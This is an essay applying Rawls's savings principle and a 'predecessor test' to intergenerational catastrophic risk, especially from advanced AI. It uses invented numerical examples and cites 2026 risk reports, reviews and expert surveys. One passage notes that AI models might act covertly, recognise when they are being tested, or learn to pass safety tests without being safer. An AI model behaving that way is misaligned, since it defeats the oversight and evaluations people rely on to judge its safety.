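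Survivable catastrophe is the clearest case for the test. After a nuclear war or the rise of a lasting tyranny, people would live for generations without just institutions, and each generation could wish that its predecessors had been more careful. A party has to consider that he may belong to any of these generations. The political catastrophe that worries Piroli and Ali is of this kind, and so is the permanent oppression that Porter and Gibbons count as an existential risk.

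Their second premise therefore holds for survivable catastrophes, and for deferred risks when the expected benefits do not compensate for the danger. It fails for dangers whose only possible effect on a generation was to prevent it from being born.

### A gamble over two generations

An example invented for this report shows how much this matters. It has at most two generations, of equal size, and the numbers measure how well their members live. If the first generation is cautious, it gets 4 and the second gets 6. If it gambles and succeeds, it gets 5 and the second gets 10. The gamble fails with probability *r*, and failure might take any of three forms.

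Suppose that the parties judge each option by the expected average wellbeing of those who exist, as Gustafsson and Mogensen propose. Caution is worth *(4 + 6)/2 = 5*, and a successful gamble is worth *(5 + 10)/2 = 7.5*. If *F* is the average after a failure, the gamble as a whole is worth *7.5(1 − r) + Fr*. This is more than 5 whenever

*r < 2.5/(7.5 − F)*.

| What failure does | First generation | Second generation | Average after failure | The gamble wins if the risk is below | Maximin rule |
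|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Prevents the second generation | 5 | nobody | 5 | 100 percent | gamble |
| Ruins the first generation, and no second follows | 1 | nobody | 1 | about 38 percent | caution |
| Ruins the second generation | 5 | 1 | 3 | about 56 percent | caution |

If failure only prevents the second generation from existing, the parties should gamble even when failure is 99 percent likely. The first generation gets 5 instead of 4 whatever happens, and the second, if it exists, gets 10 instead of 6. So a party does better under the gamble whichever generation he belongs to. The other two ways of averaging that Gustafsson and Mogensen consider give the same result. A total utilitarian would count the missing second generation as a loss, and would gamble only if the risk of failure were below 50 percent.

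The lack of any limit on the risk depends partly on these figures, in which caution happens to produce the same average as a gamble that leaves the first generation without successors. Suppose instead that society could last for a very long time, with every later generation getting 6 after caution and 10 after a successful gamble. The averages would approach 6 and 10, and the parties would gamble only if the risk of having no successors were below 80 percent. Few people would accept such a high limit on the risk of ending humanity.

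When failure would ruin the first generation, its members have a strong self-interested reason to be careful. If they considered only themselves, they would expect *5 − 4r* from the gamble and would refuse it at any risk above 25 percent. The parties, judging by the expected average, would accept a risk of up to 38 percent because that average also counts the gains of the successors who may follow. Between 25 and 38 percent, the parties would thus approve a gamble that the first generation would refuse out of self-interest.

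Maximizing the expected average permits even more risk when the danger falls on the second generation. Its members would expect *10 − 9r* from the gamble and 6 from caution, so they would want their predecessors to be cautious whenever the risk was above about 44 percent. Between 44 and 56 percent, the parties would still gamble because the first generation gains 1 for certain. They would therefore accept a higher risk of a disaster that struck their successors than of one that struck the gamblers and left no successors. A rule for imposing risk on later generations should probably not reward people for delaying the danger.

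Ruin counts more heavily if many generations must live with it. In a very long future, if every later generation got 1 after a failure, the parties would accept a risk of up to about 44 percent. If the second generation got 1 and then died out, the limit would be about 57 percent. Extinction stops the average from falling further, so the principle treats it as less serious than endless misery. That ordering is defensible, but those who worry most about extinction usually hold a very different view.

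Under caution, the worst outcome is 4. If failure only prevents the second generation from existing, everyone who exists gets at least 5, so the maximin rule selects the gamble. In the other two cases someone may get 1, so the rule selects caution, even if the chance of failure is one in a billion. The rule is therefore too strict about tiny risks to people who will live, and it doesn't limit the risk of there being no later generation.

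### Rawls's assumption that society continues

A defender of Rawls might say that his theory rules out the gamble on having no successors from the start. Piroli and Ali quote his description of political society as a "scheme of cooperation over time indefinitely". Rawls thought this conception had no place for a date on which a society would wind up its affairs. He also held that families must raise enough children for society to last.

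The assumption could be an idealisation, like full compliance. The parties would then take it for granted that society continues, and work out fair terms on that basis. The assumption would give them no grounds for rejecting a gamble that might end society, because they have already supposed that nothing will end it.

It could instead be a requirement that the parties choose only principles under which society can be expected to last. This would rule out a 99 percent risk of having no successors, whatever the survivors might gain. Rawls's idea of a society includes cooperation from one generation to the next, which gives the requirement some basis, though it may look as ad hoc as the family assumption. Porter and Gibbons appeal to the same idea when they say that passing ever higher risks to successive generations goes against the spirit of such cooperation.

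Schmidt and Barrett explain why it is difficult to get the same protection from Rawls's natural duty to support and establish just institutions. If the duty is to increase the amount of justice in the world, people may have to produce more people to live justly. If it is only to reduce injustice, extinction would fulfil it. Rawls could avoid both results by limiting the duty to maintaining just institutions for whoever lives, but a generation that left nobody behind would not violate this duty.

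Piroli and Ali note that the living also have a stake in whether society continues, because many of their projects depend on it. In the example, suppose the first generation's wellbeing fell from 5 to 3 when it learned that nobody would follow. The gamble would then raise the expected average only if the risk were below about 56 percent, and it would fail the maximin rule. This gives self-interested parties a reason to care about extinction without giving claims to people who never exist. But as with Partridge's proposal, the protection depends on what the gamblers care about and what they learn before they die.

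So the assumption fills the gap only if Rawls makes it a requirement. Even then, the parties would still have to decide how much risk of society ending is too much, because every policy carries some. Avoiding all new technology, for example, might leave people defenceless against an asteroid or a plague. The parties could not decide by asking what later generations would want, because any generation that exists to answer has already avoided that outcome.

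## What limit the test sets on AI risk

A company that builds a very powerful AI system may leave later people with better medicine and more wealth, or with machines that nobody can control. The predecessor test can limit this gamble only if the parties in the original position are allowed to consider the danger.

### Whether the parties may consider AI

Rawls lets the parties use only well-established general facts, but Porter and Gibbons count misaligned AI, whose aims differ from those its makers intended, among the disputed risks.

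The parties' principles would apply to AI even if the parties reasoned without considering it. They chose a savings principle without knowing whether their society had railways, and the principle still applies to railways. Similarly, they could limit catastrophic risk while considering only wars and plagues, and the limit would apply to any technology that turned out to be as dangerous.

Rawls explained how general principles reach particular cases through what he called the four-stage sequence, in which the veil of ignorance lifts gradually:

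1. In the original position, the parties choose principles of justice and know only general facts.
2. In an imagined constitutional convention, delegates design a constitution that fits those principles. They now know their own society's resources, level of development and political culture, but not their own places in it.
3. Legislators make laws and policies with the full range of economic and social facts before them.
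4. Judges and officials apply the laws to particular cases, and citizens follow them. Nothing is hidden from anyone at this stage.

The sequence lets Rawls postpone questions that the parties cannot answer. Porter and Gibbons quote his view that the choice between private ownership and socialism depends largely on a country's history, so nobody can settle it in advance. How to handle the danger from AI seems to be a question of this kind. The parties could agree on how much catastrophic risk a generation may pass on. Delegates who knew that companies in their country were building advanced AI could then create an agency with the power to stop them. Legislators would decide what evidence of safety a company must produce, and an inspector would check a particular system against the law.

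Legislatures can still pass laws when experts disagree. Rawls expected legislators to disagree about facts, and he thought that judgements about economic policy often rest on speculative theories. He regards a law as just if it falls within the range his principles allow and a legislature passes it under a just constitution. Two countries could therefore weigh the evidence on AI differently without either acting unjustly.

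In his later work, Rawls was stricter about basic justice and the essentials of a constitution, where he wanted citizens to avoid disputed theories. But the disagreement about AI is itself well established. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) observe that scientists have no consensus on how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but generally agree that the risk isn't zero. They apply the precautionary principle, which holds that when harm may be serious and irreversible, a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying prevention.

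The parties could adopt a precautionary principle without taking any view about AI. It would give later legislators a reason to act before the experts agree, but it would not determine how much risk is too much. It can also count against caution about AI, since a society that gives up AI might be less able to stop a plague. The limit has to come from comparing gains and losses.

### What experts and companies estimated in late 2026

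Legislators at the end of 2026 would find fairly reassuring assessments of existing AI systems and much more alarming forecasts about future ones.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that expected harm from known misalignment in its models is low, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also lists ways this could be wrong, such as that models might be better at acting covertly than the company believes, or might recognise when someone is testing them. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

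In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the misalignment argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' inability to cause a catastrophe, rather than any confidence that Anthropic's training or safeguards would have prevented one. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

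METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a separate assessment that drew on much more private data, covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, the reassurance will not last as models improve.

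Forecasts of the risk from future AI systems vary widely. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Anthropic's head of alignment science, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites higher estimates, including one from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

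Shendruk objects that no data support such percentages, and that a number makes a personal opinion sound scientific. This is a fair criticism of their precision, but it gives no reason to replace them with zero, which would be equally unsupported.

Surveys reduce the influence of a few outspoken people, but the answers depend on the questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed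 the point of view of people who fear extinction.

Researchers at University College London avoided that problem by asking more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. Existential threat was not the main concern (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*). But a person can worry most about something likely, such as disinformation, and still think there is a 5 percent chance of something far worse. In a survey reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced AI.

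None of these figures can be used directly in the predecessor test. The test applies most clearly to disasters that leave later people alive without just institutions, but the 2023 question combined these with extinction. Other definitions of catastrophe are much too broad. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed, and that five of them would still exceed 10 percent with practical countermeasures. But a financial loss of 100 billion dollars could count as a catastrophe in that study, and a rich country could suffer such a loss without losing its courts or elections.

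Better measurements may be slow to arrive. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says the science of losing control of AI is at an early stage, with no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. When a model does well on a company's tests, it is hard to know whether training made it safer or only taught it to pass. Legislators would therefore have to apply any limit to a wide range of estimates.

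### The break-even risk

The calculations from here on are the author's own, with invented numbers, and do not come from Rawls or his commentators.

Suppose that an earlier generation can take a gamble with AI that fails with probability *r*. If it succeeds, a later generation is better off by *g* than it would have been under caution. If it fails, the same generation is worse off by *L*. The gamble changes its expected wellbeing by

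*(1 − r)g − rL*,

which is positive only if

*r < g/(g + L)*.

For a gain of 1 and a loss of 5, the limit is one sixth, or about 17 percent. If the gain is only 0.1, the limit falls to about 2 percent. If members of the later generation judge by expected wellbeing, they would want their predecessors to refuse any risk above the limit. The formula applies only to people who will live whether the gamble succeeds or fails, because people who are never born have no loss to count.

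The gain and loss measure how well people live, which does not rise in proportion to their income. Arrow's formula for the value of consumption shows how much this matters. Suppose *θ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, is 1.5, and failure would leave people with a hundredth of their present income.

| Income if the gamble succeeds | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---:|
| Twice the present level | about 3 percent |
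| Ten times the present level | about 7 percent |
| Any level, however high | always below 10 percent |

On these assumptions, even unlimited wealth would not justify a 10 percent risk. The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on *θ*, and rises to about 32 percent if *θ* is 1.25. But for people who are already comfortable, the prospect of a much richer future alone does not justify a large risk.

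### Other decision rules

The maximin rule forbids a generation to risk a catastrophe if it has an alternative whose worst outcome is less bad. For a rich society, AI seems to fit Rawls's conditions for using the rule quite well. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes, people can already live decently without taking the gamble, and they could hardly accept the lasting tyranny it might bring. Picchio notes that Rawls thought the danger of an unacceptable outcome might be enough by itself to justify maximin.

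That makes maximin more plausible here than for saving, where the worst outcome was only that a poor generation would be somewhat poorer. Maximin is less plausible for a society that still lacks just institutions and has much to gain from AI. In any society, it would forbid accepting a one in a billion risk of catastrophe in return for a cure for cancer, and few people would agree to that prohibition.

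Maximax would permit any risk, because the best outcome of the gamble is better than the best outcome of caution. But Picchio recommends the rule only when there is no chance of an outcome that the parties could hardly accept. A gamble on AI that might destroy just institutions does not meet this condition, so his argument for saving does not support it.

The parties could also use a range of probabilities, as Gustafsson and Mogensen suggest, and judge each option by its lowest expected value across that range. Suppose credible estimates of the chance of catastrophe run from 1 to 50 percent, and that, compared with caution, the gamble gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 5 if it ends in catastrophe. The gamble is then worth 0.94 more than caution at 1 percent and 2 less at 50 percent. The parties would refuse it until the highest credible estimate fell below one sixth.

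This seems the most reasonable rule when the evidence is so poor. It allows tiny risks but requires developers to provide evidence that the risk is small, and Cotra doubts that anyone can yet do this confidently even for the next few months. The hard part is deciding which estimates are credible. If one researcher's estimate of 70 percent were enough, any pessimist could veto a project, and the rule would be nearly as strict as maximin. If legislators counted only the estimates of companies that profit from AI, the rule would hardly restrain anyone.

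### Gains that nobody can claim

Rawls thinks that once a society has reached the steady state, later generations have no claim of justice to be richer, though they do have a claim to inherit just institutions. If only gains that people have a claim to can justify endangering those institutions, then *g* is zero in a rich society, and so is the limit on risk. If extra wealth counts for a little, the limit falls gradually toward zero as the gain shrinks. With a loss of 5, the limit is 2 percent for a gain of 0.1 and 0.2 percent for a gain of 0.01.

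People hold guardians to a similar standard. A man who looks after enough money for his niece's education may not bet it on a horse for the chance to buy her a yacht, even at good odds, because she is entitled only to the education.

But the parties in the original position prefer more income whether or not anyone has a claim to it. If they compare only their expected shares, they will therefore count the yacht. The limit falls to zero only if Rawls fixes the purpose of the principle in advance, as he had to do for saving to stop at the steady state.

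A limit of zero also needs a qualification, because a society that refuses AI still faces other dangers. Let *q* be the probability that a catastrophe of the same kind happens without AI, and let *r* be the total probability with it. The gamble is then better than caution if

*r < (g + qL)/(g + L)*.

If *g* is zero, this becomes *r < q*. A society that faced a 3 percent risk of a ruinous war or plague could adopt AI that brought the total risk below 3 percent, even if nobody had a claim to greater wealth. Developers who say that AI will protect later people are therefore making the right kind of argument, but they need to show that AI would reduce the total risk.

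### AI as a form of saving

Defenders of rapid AI development could object that "wealth" misdescribes what they pass on. Rawls counted knowledge and skills as capital, and Picchio includes technological know-how among the things that make a society productive. On that view, AI that can teach, diagnose disease and make discoveries is an unusually valuable form of saving, and a generation that refused to develop it might fail in its duty.

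This reply is much stronger for poor societies than for rich ones. If a society cannot yet afford courts and schools, AI may bring its people benefits they can claim as a matter of justice. Suppose that its people live on 1, that just institutions would bring them to 5, and that a failed gamble would leave them with 0. Suppose also that a party is equally likely to belong to any of twenty coming generations, though Rawls would question this assumption.

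| What happens without the gamble | Wellbeing without it | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---:|
| Just institutions never arrive | 1 for all twenty generations | 80 percent |
| Ordinary saving brings them two generations later | 1 for two generations, then 5 for eighteen | 8 percent |

In both cases, a successful gamble gives all twenty generations 5, and failure gives them all 0. In the first row, each generation could gain 4 or lose 1. In the second, only two generations could gain anything, and the other eighteen would risk losing institutions they would have had anyway. AI's contribution to justice can therefore justify a large risk only if there is no safer way to achieve the same result.

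There is usually a safer way. Much of the benefit to a poor country could come from existing AI, and only the additional benefit of a more dangerous system can count in favour of building it. Rawls also claimed in *The Law of Peoples* that whether a society can have just institutions depends more on its political culture than on its wealth. If he was right, AI might make a poor country much richer without bringing it much closer to justice.

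A poor society may still have a legitimate complaint if rich ones stop all development once they are comfortable. But that complaint would support sharing AI's benefits more widely before it supported increasing the danger for everyone.

### When every generation uses the permission

The predecessor test applies to a principle that all generations follow, so a risk that looks acceptable once must also be acceptable when every generation may take it. If the risks are independent and each generation takes the full amount allowed, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls with each generation.

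| Risk each generation may take | Chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten generations | For a hundred generations |
|---|---:|---:|
| One sixth | about 16 percent | almost none |
| 1 percent | about 90 percent | about 37 percent |
| 0.1 percent | about 99 percent | about 90 percent |

A party who might belong to the tenth generation has to consider all ten gambles, because losing any one of them could leave him without just institutions. Suppose success brings a lasting gain of 1 and failure a lasting loss of 5. If the gains add up, ten successes would leave him better off by 10, but with a one-sixth risk of failure each time, he should expect to be about 2.6 worse off than under caution. He would want to limit the risk to about 10 percent per generation. If later successes add nothing to the first, because people soon have all the wealth they can use, the limit is about 1.8 percent.

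Someone might reply that the danger from AI will come only once. If people get through the arrival of very powerful AI safely, that AI might protect their descendants permanently. The parties could then allow the generation that faces the transition to take a larger risk. But they would need a rule that later generations could not also use to justify risks from their own inventions, and many generations have believed they lived at a turning point.

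The parties could handle this by setting a risk budget for all generations together, somewhat like a savings schedule. If they allowed a total risk of one sixth over a hundred generations and divided it evenly, each generation could take a risk of about 0.18 percent. A generation could take more only if it had good evidence that doing so would reduce the risks its successors faced. Even without knowing how many generations there will be, the parties could see that one generation should not use most of the budget merely to become richer.

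### Rivals who will not comply

All these limits assume full compliance, but AI companies and governments have no assurance that others will comply. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that Anthropic co-founder Clark reprinted in full. They warned that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump resisted a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage.

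Rivalry can raise the limit considerably. Suppose a country would gain only 0.1 from a risky system and could lose 5, so that under full compliance it should accept a risk of about 2 percent. Suppose also that a rival will build such a system anyway, at a 15 percent risk to both countries (*q*). Under the formula, the first country may then join in as long as the total risk is below one sixth. If the rival reasons in the same way, it can treat one sixth as the risk it faces in any case, which raises its own limit to about 18 percent. Each step seems reasonable to the country taking it, but both countries end up accepting a risk that neither would have chosen.

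Many people with security expertise already seem uneasy about this trade. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61 percent of national security professionals surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached or passed the level at which they would stop pushing to maintain American leadership.

If a rival refuses to cooperate, a country may be excused from a sacrifice that would protect nobody. It must still take care over risks it could easily reduce, and be willing to negotiate. For AI, Rawls's natural duty to help establish just institutions would mean helping to create agreements that let rivals verify each other's compliance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that halting the AI race would require coordination among all the relevant companies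 and governments, a very demanding condition.

Even a successful agreement might not last. Kobayashi argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Society* that selfish people find it easy to abandon a savings agreement once the veil of ignorance lifts. The poor would resist if the rich tried to abolish support for them, but the people harmed when the living stop saving have not been born and cannot object.

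An agreement on AI has one advantage over an agreement on saving, because a country that breaks it may endanger living rivals, who can retaliate, as well as its successors. The threat of retaliation helps with dangers that might strike soon, but Kobayashi's problem still applies fully to deferred risks. If two governments knew that their AI systems would be safe for a century and dangerous afterwards, both would gain by jointly cancelling their agreement.

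### A domestic principle and a global danger

Rawls distinguished three levels of justice: local (within associations such as families and firms), domestic (within one society) and global (between peoples). Picchio points out that the savings principle belongs to domestic justice. This makes sense for most saving, because a country's schools and roads mainly benefit its own later citizens. But an AI failure could ruin the institutions of countries that had no part in building the AI.

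A purely domestic test would leave those losses out. Suppose a country with 4 percent of the world's population takes a gamble that would bring each of its own successors a gain of 1 if it succeeded and everyone in the world a loss of 5 if it failed. If the country counted only its own successors, it could accept a risk of failure of up to one sixth. If it counted everyone, but the gain still went only to its own successors, the limit would fall to about 0.8 percent. Sharing the same total gain equally with the whole world would not raise the limit, because each person would get only 0.04. The limit would return to one sixth only if everyone in the world gained 1, which is 25 times as much in total.

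Even a gain of that size would not give foreigners a say in the decision. Rawls imagined a second original position in which representatives of peoples agree on principles for dealing with one another. It would be natural to let these representatives apply the predecessor test too, although Rawls did not use this second position to limit catastrophic risk. The representatives would not know whether their own people built advanced AI or only lived with the consequences, so they would want earlier generations of every people to have counted foreign losses in full.

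Druzin and colleagues argue that existing law already supports a similar duty. In their view, precaution is a general principle of international law, and the human right to life requires states to regulate AI that might cause extinction. If courts accepted this, governments would have a duty to act even without a new treaty. But lawyers still dispute what the precautionary principle requires, and Druzin and colleagues do not derive a numerical limit from it. Governments would still have to agree on how much risk one country may impose on others, and those with the most advanced AI would have the least to gain from a strict limit.
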